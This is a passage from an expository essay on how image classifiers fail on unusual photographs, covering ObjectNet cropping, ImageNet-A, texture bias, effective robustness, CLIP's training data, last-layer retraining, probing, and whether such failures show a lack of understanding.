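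Accuracy on the cropped photographs was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole ones, which removes about a quarter to a third of the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet. But whole photographs scored lower in Borji's software than in the published results, so it is fairer to compare cropped and whole photographs within his software. There, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, which suggests that it removes about half of the drop or a little more. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Borji calculates that even if cropping added 25 points to the best published scores, the networks would still do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

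*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which describes networks trained on larger collections of images, also found a clear improvement on ObjectNet when the test used Borji's boxes.

Cropping removes the surroundings, but it also makes the object larger and indicates which object the tester means. Those last two changes would help even a network that made no use of backgrounds, so we can't conclude that the surroundings caused the part of the drop that cropping removes. Borji found a further improvement when he removed the remaining background inside the box. This is better evidence that the surroundings matter, because the box had already located the object.

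Whether the rest of the drop reflects a weakness in the networks depends partly on how hard the photographs are for people. Barbu and colleagues write that a small percentage of the viewpoints, rotations and objects are difficult for people. Borji looked through the photographs and thinks that many are hard even for people, though he calls this part of his work somewhat anecdotal. He also found that photographs that were easier for people tended to be easier for the networks.

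Beery and colleagues also cropped images to the animals, and they trained a new network on the crops instead of only testing an existing one.

| Pictures | Error at training sites | Error at new sites | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points | 140% |

They emphasise that a gap between old and new sites remains after cropping. The gap halved in percentage points but grew as a ratio, and neither measure is obviously the right one. The halving matters more to someone counting animals at a new site, because the network now mislabels one picture in five instead of two in five. The remaining gap doesn't have a single cause, since lighting and camera type still differ and a rectangular box still contains some background.

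### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected real photographs that networks misclassify. They chose 200 ImageNet categories that are hard to confuse, so that errors would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded many photographs of each from public websites and kept only those that two ResNet-50s both got wrong on ten different crops, with neither network giving the right label a probability above 15%.

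ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs. Its dragonfly photographs came from 81,413 candidates. Filtering with the ResNet-50s left 8,925, and limiting how often the same confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx", reduced these to 1,452. Graduate students then picked 80 that were clear and showed only one of the categories.

Another network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while typical networks get at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A.

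These scores don't measure how often networks fail. The 80 dragonflies are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and the selection removed every success. Before the later steps, the two ResNet-50s had failed the strict test on only 11% of the dragonflies, a figure that includes any blurred or wrongly labelled photographs. Selection raised the human score, however, because people had removed the photographs they found unclear.

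DenseNet-121's score of 2% does show that different networks make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks each label about 90% of ordinary photographs correctly. If their errors were unrelated, the second would correctly label about 90% of the photographs that the first got wrong. If their errors were identical, it would get none of them right, so 2% is close to the lowest possible score. Some of this agreement comes from the filter, since a photograph that two networks get wrong on ten crops each is likely to be difficult for any similar network. But people can label these photographs, so the networks share a difficulty that people don't have.

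Comparisons between networks on this set are also biased against ResNet-50, which scores close to zero because the set was built from images it misclassified. A new network could easily score higher by making different mistakes, even if it makes no fewer overall.

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed some causes of the networks' errors while sorting tens of thousands of candidate images. Networks seemed to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. These are plausible examples of reliance on surroundings, but nobody removed the snow, for example, to see whether the label changed.

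#### Misleading textures

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) report in *Err on the Side of Texture* that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A have a texture that is unusual for their class, and that this mismatch explains why networks mislabel them.

They first showed a ResNet-50 about 360,000 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as grids, stripes and honeycombs, and recorded which labels it gave each texture. The network might label a grid "window screen" most of the time and occasionally give it a few other labels. To identify the texture in a photograph, they compared the network's probabilities for that photograph with these records and chose the texture with the most similar pattern of labels. The usual texture of a class is the one this method finds most often in ImageNet photographs of that class.

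This makes the main result partly circular. If the network labels a photograph of a dragonfly "window screen", its probabilities will resemble those for a grid, so the method will find a grid in the photograph whether or not one is there. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabels, so the method will usually assign them the texture of a wrong class. The paper also finds that networks are up to 67 points more accurate on photographs with the usual texture for their class, and this result is partly circular for the same reason.

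Hoak and colleagues checked the method by asking ten graduate students to choose the best of four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But networks label most ordinary photographs correctly, and a correct label is a good guide to texture. Window screens, for example, have grids. Asking people about the textures in mislabelled photographs, without showing them the network's answer, would be a stronger check.

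The work has better evidence that texture can be sufficient for a confident label than that it is necessary. More than 25,000 of the artificial textures, about 7%, received a label with a probability close to 100%, although none contained an object. Hoak and colleagues also conclude that confident and accurate answers *necessitate* the right texture, but they didn't test this by removing texture. When Burgert and colleagues filtered out some of the texture, networks kept more than half of their accuracy.

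### Effective robustness

Every network does worse on sets like these, and networks that are more accurate on ordinary photographs usually do better on the unusual ones too. A network may therefore score high on ObjectNet only because it is more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduces a measure, based on tests of 204 models, that corrects for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

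The first step is to plot accuracy on the unusual ("shifted") photographs against accuracy on ordinary ones, for networks with no special training to make them robust. The points lie close to a line. This line, called *β*, gives the accuracy on shifted photographs that one would expect from a network's ordinary accuracy. A network's *effective robustness* is how far it is above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted photographs − *β*(accuracy on ordinary photographs)

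A second quantity, *relative robustness*, is a network's accuracy on shifted photographs with a particular training method minus its accuracy on them without that method.

As an invented example, suppose that standard networks with 70% ordinary accuracy get 50% on the shifted photographs, and those with 80% get 62%. If we simplify by treating the line as straight in ordinary percentages (the published fit uses a logarithmic scale), each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds 1.2 points of accuracy on the shifted photographs.

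| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| The same, with training method A | 70% | 57% | 50% | +7 |
| The same, with training method B | 60% | 46% | 38% | +8 |
| A larger standard network | 85% | 68% | 68% | 0 |

Method B has the highest effective robustness, but it makes the network worse on both kinds of photograph. Its relative robustness is 46 − 56 = −10. Method A has an effective robustness of 7 points and a relative robustness of only 1. The larger network has no effective robustness, but it is the best choice for labelling shifted photographs.

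Under the 2020 study's standard, both quantities should therefore be positive. Few of the models tested met this standard, and none had large values of both. Training on more, and more varied, images helped but didn't close the gap. Networks that resisted artificial damage such as noise or blur were not reliably better on naturally unusual photographs, so adding noise to ImageNet photographs is a poor substitute for testing on new photographs.

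Effective robustness measures how much accuracy a network keeps but doesn't identify the cues it uses. A network on the line might have learned both objects and backgrounds better than its predecessors, in the same proportions. A network above the line might have learned to ignore backgrounds, or it might have been trained on photographs like the shifted ones.

### Web-scale training data

Most of the networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2019, so their scores are a poor guide to the models in use in 2026. Unusual surroundings still affect recent models, in which Gairola and colleagues found gaps of 5 to 11 points this year. Those gaps are far smaller than ObjectNet's 40 to 45 points, but the two tests use different photographs, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

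Rerunning the old tests doesn't settle whether newer models have learned objects, because the training data has changed. CLIP and its successors learn from hundreds of millions of web images or more, including sketches, cluttered rooms and presumably many cows on beaches. A photograph that was out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet may resemble many of the images CLIP was trained on.

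Exact copies are the simplest form of this problem. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet photograph so that anyone could find copies in a training collection by searching for the border. Testers remove it before using the images. This method can't find training images that are merely similar to the test images, which are probably far more common on the web than exact copies.

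CLIP performs unusually well on shifted test sets, and *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) investigates whether this is because its training data contains similar images. The researchers started with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and removed duplicates, which left about 200 million. They used CLIP's internal representations to measure how similar each training image was to the images in a test set. Then they removed either the most similar or the least similar images and trained new CLIP models on the rest.

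The experimenters' choice of which training images to remove affected CLIP more than it affected a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet data pruned in the same way, so CLIP does benefit from training images similar to the test images. But when they removed enough similar images to make CLIP's training data no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is, its accuracy fell on some sets and stayed high overall. They concluded that similarity to the test images can't be the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy.

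The conclusion depends on which training images count as similar to the test images. Removing the closest matches to a test set of sketches still leaves many other sketches in the training data. A model trained on what remains has seen many line drawings, while a network trained on ImageNet has seen very few. Testing the first model on sketches therefore measures whether it can label new drawings rather than whether it can generalize from photographs to drawings.

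The same difficulty arises in measuring CLIP's effective robustness. The trend line is fitted mostly to networks trained on ImageNet, whose training photographs resemble ImageNet's test photographs more than the shifted ones. CLIP was not trained specifically on ImageNet, so both test sets differ somewhat from its training data. It could be above the line partly because it has less of an advantage on ImageNet's test photographs.

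CLIP's high scores still have some value. If a collection shows cows on grass, on sand and in snow, the landscape no longer predicts the label well, and a network trained on it is more likely to learn the animal. But a large enough network could also learn each combination separately, and recognise a cow on a beach because its training data included many cows on beaches. Both networks would pass a test on beaches. To tell them apart, a tester needs to show cows in surroundings where the training data has none, and confirming that it has none means searching hundreds of millions of images.

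## What a model has learned and what it uses

A classifier that labels a cow on a beach "seashore" may still contain information about the cow, but we can't tell from the label whether it does. To find out, researchers have tried to read the information from the network's internal activations. They have also retrained a small part of a network, or asked the same model a different question, to see whether the answers change.

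### Four states of a cue

A cue such as an animal's shape is *absent* from a model if nothing in the model's activations distinguishes one shape from another. It is *decodable* if a simple classifier can read the shape from the activations. The model *uses* the shape if changing the shape can change the model's answer, and *prefers* it to another cue if the answer matches the shape when the two conflict. A model that prefers a cue also uses it, and a cue that a model uses is normally decodable, but a cue can be decodable without affecting any answer.

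Suppose four classifiers tell cows from camels by adding points. Each cue adds points if it suggests a cow and subtracts them if it suggests a camel. A total above zero means "cow". The table gives each classifier's total for an ordinary cow standing on sand.

| Classifier | State of the shape | Shape | Hide | Landscape | Total for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Absent | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 + 1 − 4 = −3 |
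| B | Decodable but not used | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 + 1 − 4 = −3 |
| C | Used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| D | Preferred to the hide | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 |

All four answer "camel", because the landscape outweighs everything else. The mistake therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned shape or uses it. Other pictures can separate some of the models. A cow with a camel's hide on a plain grey background gets +1 from D and −1 from the others. A cow's silhouette on the same background has no hide, so it gets points from C and D and none from A and B. No picture can separate A from B, since they always give the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the models.

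### Shape in networks that answer by texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) showed Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images to two networks trained on ImageNet and recorded the activations at the end of the convolutional layers. Keeping the networks' weights fixed, they then trained one classifier to name the shape in each image and another to name the texture, each using only weighted sums of these activations. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table compares these classifiers with the networks' own answers.

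| | Shape, network's answers | Shape, decoded | Texture, network's answers | Texture, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19% | 78% | 32% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% | 66% | 41% | 81% |

The comparison favours the added classifiers, because they were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not. This probably explains why the figure for texture is also higher with decoding than in the networks' answers. But decoding about quadruples the figure for shape and only about doubles the figure for texture. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, even though the network's answers favoured texture. Shape became harder to decode in the last layers, so these layers seem to discard some information about shape.

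Hermann and colleagues also examined where the preference for texture comes from. They trained new networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The large letter served as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so the two differed only in size. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape easily, which suggests the preference comes from how people train them on ImageNet.

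Standard training uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, and many of them cut through the object's outline. Training with larger crops and random changes to colour and sharpness made ResNet-50 much more likely to classify pictures by shape. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the row above and adds to them.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
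|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More distorted pictures and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network's answer matched one of the two cues in about 60% of images under standard training and 62% at the end, so shape bias rose because answers moved from texture to shape, not because the network got worse at recognizing the cues. It did become less accurate on ordinary photographs.

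The network's design affected shape bias less than the training pictures did. Replacing convolution with a form of attention lowered the bias from 23% to 20%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 15% to 37%, a spread of 22 points, whereas changing the training pictures raised the bias by 43 points.

### Two cues that predict the label equally well

If shape and colour both predict the label perfectly, a network could learn either or both. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which features networks learn, using artificial pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They made training sets in which two of these features always went together (all triangles were red, for example) and then measured how easily they could decode each feature from the trained network.

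In each pair of features, one was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, so networks seem to build on whatever is easiest to extract at the start. This would make sense because little loss remains to reduce once one cue predicts the label perfectly. In AlexNet, the less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before. Shape had the advantage over texture here, but cue-conflict tests find the opposite in networks trained on ImageNet, so neither cue is easier in general.

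Networks can rely more on an easy cue than a hard one even when the easy cue is less reliable. In a second experiment, small networks received lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of pictures. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, which depended on how the numbers combined. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks already relied more on the easy one when it agreed only 80% of the time.

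Researchers could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network used it, and more powerful decoders didn't recover it much better. When the network didn't use the feature, the information was nearly absent, at least in any form they could read. So a network that ignores a useful cue has sometimes failed to learn it.

### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a simple way to test whether networks that misclassify objects on unusual backgrounds have learned the objects. One of its main examples is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds cut out and pasted onto backgrounds, which the network has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on a matching background. The two matching combinations have 3,498 and 1,057 pictures, and the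 two mismatched ones have 184 and 56.

Kirichenko and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They took a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.
2. They removed its last layer and kept all its other weights fixed.
3. They took pictures from outside the training set, with equal numbers from each of the four combinations, so that the background no longer predicted the bird.
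4. They trained a new last layer on these pictures. They did this ten times with different selections and averaged the weights.

Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, but this average weights each combination by its share of the training set, so it mostly reflects pictures in which the background helps.

The gain shows that the network contained information about birds because of what a last layer can do. It only weighs the activations it receives:

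score = Σ *w*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ(*x*) + *b*

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) are the activations for image *x*. Retraining leaves them fixed and changes only the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*. Suppose the activations contained information only about the background. The network would then classify landbirds on water as waterbirds just as often as it did waterbirds on water. If that rate were 80%, it would be right about 80% of the waterbirds and 20% of the landbirds. The two accuracies always add up to 100%, so accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background could never exceed 50%.

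By the same reasoning, the original network was already using the bird, since it scored 74.9%, but it gave the background too much weight. A network trained on a more extreme version of the dataset, in which every training image had a matching background, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. A network that ignored the birds completely could have scored the same. Yet when Kirichenko and colleagues put the same birds on plain grey, the network got 94% right without retraining. They also found that its score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the invented example with cows and camels.

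#### Where the bird features came from

The network may have learned its bird features from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with a new last layer for Waterbirds, reached 88.7% on the worst combination of bird and background. A network trained only on Waterbirds scored 6.9%, and retraining its last layer raised this to just 53.9%, little better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that training on misleading backgrounds did not destroy the bird features, but it is weak evidence that such training can create them.

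Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pictures, about 4,800. Results on a larger set of celebrity photographs support their explanation. The task was to identify blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures showed blond men, so a network could use gender as a shortcut. In a network that had not been pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 39.8% to 85.0%. The network must therefore have learned about hair from photographs in which gender was a misleading cue.

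Reweighting also has limits when shape and texture conflict. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' stylised photographs, its shape bias rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those photographs gives a shape bias of 81%. The last layer therefore accounts for some of the preference for texture, but much of it arises in earlier layers, which may lack good shape features or combine them with texture.

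A more recent candidate for a feature that classifiers lack is the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues found that ResNet-50's activations reflect an anagram's pieces more than the animal they form, but this doesn't prove that the network hasn't learned the arrangement. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy and a hard feature, and its activations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy one alone. Comparing activations can therefore miss a hard feature that a network has learned. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on object anagrams would test more directly whether its activations contain information about the arrangement.

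### Changing the question

Vision-language models allow another test, because the tester can change the question without changing the weights. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed such models the cue-conflict images and asked which of 16 options best described each. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

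They then reworded the question to ask for the shape or the texture. They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, giving it the resulting shape bias as feedback. Changing only the wording produced shape biases from 49% to 72%, while the models named one of the two cues about as often as before. Prompts for texture generally had more effect than prompts for shape.

The image network in these models typically receives only the picture, so its output doesn't depend on the question. If changing the question changes the answer from the shape to the texture, that output must have contained information about both.

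The ordinary answers did not show this. The three models that Gavrikov and colleagues could examine gave nearly all the probability to a single option. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of cases. From these probabilities alone, someone might conclude that the model had detected only one of the two cues.

A shift of 23 points leaves most answers unchanged, and for those images the experiment doesn't show that both cues were available. The search also optimised the prompts on the test images, so other images might show a smaller effect. People respond to instructions in a similar way. Their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shapes.

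### Objections to decoding

When a simple classifier can identify an object's shape from a network's activations, the classifier itself may have learned to recognise shapes. For example, a large enough classifier can learn to find cows in the raw pixels of photographs, and this shows only what the classifier has learned, because no other network has processed the pixels. Restricting the classifier to weighted sums of the activations reduces this problem because it can then do little processing of its own, but it can still succeed using features that have little to do with what the network learned.

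Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an AlexNet with random weights, which had learned nothing. From untrained networks, they could also identify the letters in images of a large letter made of small ones. They identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A decoding score therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network on the same images.

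Kirichenko and colleagues made a stricter comparison using pictures with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top half always matched the label during training, the network relied on it completely and got every mismatched picture in the worst group wrong. For digits and clothing, a new last layer could still classify the bottom half well.

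The control was a network trained on the top halves only, which was also given a new last layer. It identified the bottom half correctly 92.5% of the time for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, though it had never seen clothing or vehicles before its last layer was retrained. The original network was clearly better only for digits, at 99%. Successful decoding of clothing was therefore no evidence that the original network had learned about clothes. When the top half matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the original networks beat the control on all three tasks, so a few exceptions were enough for them to learn something about the bottom half.

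A *control task* tests the added classifier instead of the network. With Waterbirds, a tester could divide the bird species into two arbitrary groups and train the same kind of classifier to tell the groups apart. If it learned the arbitrary groups as easily as waterbirds and landbirds, its success with the real groups would be weak evidence of how the network represents birds.

Even a well-controlled decoding result doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers can intervene on the activations, for example by removing whatever distinguishes the two kinds of bird and checking whether the label changes. The 2026 experiment did this when it added an average "farm" activation to the activations for a picture of a cow on a beach. Alzahrani and colleagues' test also intervened, by increasing attention to the counted parts. Such results are also open to interpretation,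 because an intervention may produce activations that no real picture would, or may change other information at the same time.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. Chomsky introduced the distinction for language, where a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has made a slip.

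Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore showed them objects that appeared to float, and the infants stared longer at these than at objects resting on something. A fairer test can also confirm that two species differ. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one with sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

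Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or fit the task to each. He doesn't expect one experiment to do all three. His example of fitting the task is recognising objects in small patches of photographs. People suddenly fail when a patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks seemed fundamentally different because their performance declined gradually on the same patches, but the experimenters had chosen those patches to suit people. The networks also failed suddenly when tested on patches chosen to suit them.

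#### Exposure time

Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture only briefly, and they still nearly always chose the shape. So although time to study a picture gives a person an advantage over a network that processes it once, extra viewing time can't explain why people's answers differed from the networks'.

Viewing time matters more for adversarial images. When Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images briefly, most made only somewhat more mistakes. This shows that part of the original difference between people and classifiers came from viewing conditions, but Firestone overstates the result when he writes that people classify the altered cat as a dog.

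#### Answer options

A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot output "a cat with elephant skin" or "this looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". Firestone points out that two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble" without seeing it differently. Many networks label a teapot with the surface of a golf ball "golf ball", which people would probably rank high too. Comparing people's and networks' ranked lists of labels would be fairer than comparing their first choices.

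His main evidence is his own work with Zhou, in which people who had to choose from a machine's labels often picked the one the machine had picked. Objections to that work weaken this evidence but do not eliminate it. Reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* noted that its reanalysis still found agreement significantly above chance.

The human baseline also needs checking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The human scores in Alzahrani and colleagues' counting test are a mild example, because they are based on majority votes.

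#### Unfamiliar styles of image

Most people have seen thousands of drawings and silhouettes, so a network trained on photographs may do worse than people on them because the style is unfamiliar rather than because it hasn't learned the shapes. Firestone notes that networks classify images by shape after training on stylised or distorted photographs, and infers that they could have done so earlier if their training had required it.

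Retraining a whole network on stylised images can show that it is able to learn about shape, but not that the original network had done so, because the new training may have taught it. Retraining only the last layer is a better test of what the network had already learned, since the features stay the same. By that test, a standard ResNet-50 has usable information about shape, but far less than a network whose layers were all trained on stylised images.

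#### A difference that remains

Firestone also describes a failure that his three adjustments don't explain. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge abstract line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, so limiting their time or eyesight wouldn't make the comparison fairer to the networks. The two possible answers were the same for people and machines, and the networks had trained on this kind of drawing.

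## What the tests say about understanding

Some writers conclude from a mislabelled cow on a beach that the classifier doesn't understand cows. To get from a wrong label to a claim about understanding, they need an argument like this one:

1. Whoever understands a kind of object tracks what makes something an object of that kind.
2. Whoever tracks this gives the right answer when only the accompanying cues change, and a new answer when the object changes.
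3. The model does not do this.
4. Therefore, the model does not understand that kind of object.

A classifier tracks a property, in this sense, if its answers depend on that property. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises.

### What makes something a cow

An animal is presumably a cow because of its ancestry or genes, and a photograph shows neither. People seem to think of animals in roughly this way. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychology research suggesting that people treat categories as having a hidden essence. People resist the idea that changing an animal's surface changes what kind of thing it is, but they resist it less for manufactured objects.

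So neither a person nor a network looking at a photograph can directly track what makes something a cow. The first premise is plausible only if it means tracking visible signs that stay with the cow in any setting. A cow on a beach still has horns but no grass around it, so a classifier that relies on the landscape still fails to meet this requirement. But signs other than outlines can meet it. Elephant skin stays with the elephant, so a network that recognises elephants by their skin is tracking a sign of elephants. It misclassifies a cat that has been given elephant skin, much as a person who relies on outlines may mistake a life-sized plastic cow for a real one.

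For some labels, such as wheat fields in satellite images, there is little to track besides the surface. One could go further and argue that a classifier's labels never name objects. Training attaches "tench" to whole photographs, many of which show an angler's fingers, so the network may have correctly learned what "tench" means in its training set. On this view, the network made no error, but it learned a category of photographs instead of a kind of fish.

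#### Alien patterns and artefacts

Tiny pixel patterns are a harder case because people can't see them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that these patterns help to identify objects in ordinary photographs. The usual question is whether they are real patterns or noise, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests a third possibility: they could be *artefacts*, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, like lens flare in a photograph.

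Artefacts can carry information, and Buckner's best example comes from mathematics. Adding up smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from low to high, but the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is therefore a reliable sign of where the signal jumps, but not of the signal's real height. In the same way, photographs of deer might reliably produce some pattern inside a network even though that pattern corresponds to nothing about a deer.

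The patterns might also be real properties of the objects that people can't perceive. Some animals, and a few people, have four kinds of colour receptor in their eyes instead of three, and can see contrasts that are present in a bird's plumage but invisible to everyone else. If non-robust features are like this, a network that uses them recognises deer by real signs that people miss.

Preferring the signs that people notice needs some justification, and Buckner connects this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't explain why scientists predict that emeralds will still be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice features that were useful to their ancestors. But he also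 expected mature sciences to move beyond these features, so his answer doesn't rule out alien ones.

To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data. A pattern that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned without labels, which by that standard is some evidence that the features are artefacts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a method can also miss a real pattern. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help someone time the heartbeat but would mislead someone who needed the voltage to set a pacemaker.

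Even if the patterns are real, they are a poor basis for tracking deer, because an adversary can reverse them without visibly changing the deer. Removing the deer's outline takes a much larger edit. A network that relied only on such patterns would track deer, but only as long as nobody tampered with the photographs.

### Competent observers who fail

Mislabelling an altered picture does not by itself show a lack of understanding, because people understand chairs and dogs and still mislabel some altered pictures of them. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The better models were more accurate than people on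 12 of the 17 sets. One of them, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and beat people by a large margin overall.

People may have failed because the conditions were bad. Geirhos and colleagues say that people might do better with more time. The second premise should therefore say that whoever tracks the object gives the right answer *under good conditions*. The same qualification should apply to the model, because a silhouette may be as bad a condition for a network that has only seen photographs as a 200-millisecond glimpse is for a person.

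This excuse needs limits, because otherwise no failure could count against a model. A defender should have to name the bad condition and show that the model succeeds without it. Kirichenko and colleagues did this when they found that a network misled by backgrounds could still classify most of the birds on a plain grey background.

### One failure in numbers

How much a failure counts depends on how often a model that *has* the concept would also fail. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

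odds after a failure = odds before × P(failure, without the concept) / P(failure, with the concept)

A mistake that looks absurd can be only modest evidence that a model lacks a concept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the concept of a cow fails a certain test 90% of the time, and that a model with the concept fails it 40% of the time because the images look strange. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the concept by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. For a tester who started with even odds, this raises the probability from 50% to about 69%.

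A control can make the same failure stronger evidence. Suppose a tester cuts out cows and pastes them onto beaches. The tester can also paste each cow onto another pasture, as in Xiao and colleagues' control, and count a failure on the beach only if the model classified the pasture version correctly. If this lowers the 40% and leaves the 90% unchanged, the ratio rises.

| Failure rate with the concept | One failure multiplies the odds by | Probability that the model lacks the concept, starting from even odds |
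|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |

The counting test by Alzahrani and colleagues has two controls. The models did well on ordinary pictures from the same image generator, so the general look of generated pictures can't explain most of their failures on the altered ones. People got nearly all the altered pictures right, so the extra legs and heads must be visible. Neither control accounts for how unfamiliar a five-headed giraffe is to a model that has never seen one, so the low human failure rate is not an estimate of how often a model that could count would fail.

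Repeating the test adds limited evidence because the failures are probably not independent. If the strange style makes a model fail on one silhouette, it will probably make it fail on the next nine too. Ten independent failures would multiply the odds by 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300. In the extreme case, where each model either fails on all ten silhouettes or passes on all ten, the ten failures multiply the odds by only 2.25. A failure on a different kind of test, with a different possible explanation, adds much more evidence than a failure on another silhouette.

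### Degrees of failure

The calculation treats having the concept as all or nothing, and so does the third premise, that the model does not give the right answers. But models get some answers right. Xiao and colleagues' networks, for example, correctly classified most objects on random backgrounds. If the premise means that the model sometimes fails, it is true of every model, but also of people. Taking it to mean that the model always fails would make it false of nearly every model in these experiments. A fairer reading would fall somewhere in between, but someone would have to choose the threshold, because the tests do not provide one.

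The premise also has to be about a particular model. Networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy got very different scores on Doshi and colleagues' anagrams, so a failure by one is weak evidence about another. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger versions did better on altered images in most families of downloadable models, but worse in the Gemma-3 family. In the 2021 comparison, training on more images improved accuracy on altered pictures more than a new design did. It is therefore much harder to support the claim that image classifiers in general don't understand objects than the same claim about one network from 2015.

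The evidence most directly supports a conclusion about degree, such as that a network recognizes cows well in pastures and badly elsewhere. Most people mean more than this when they say that a model does not understand cows.

### Passing for other reasons

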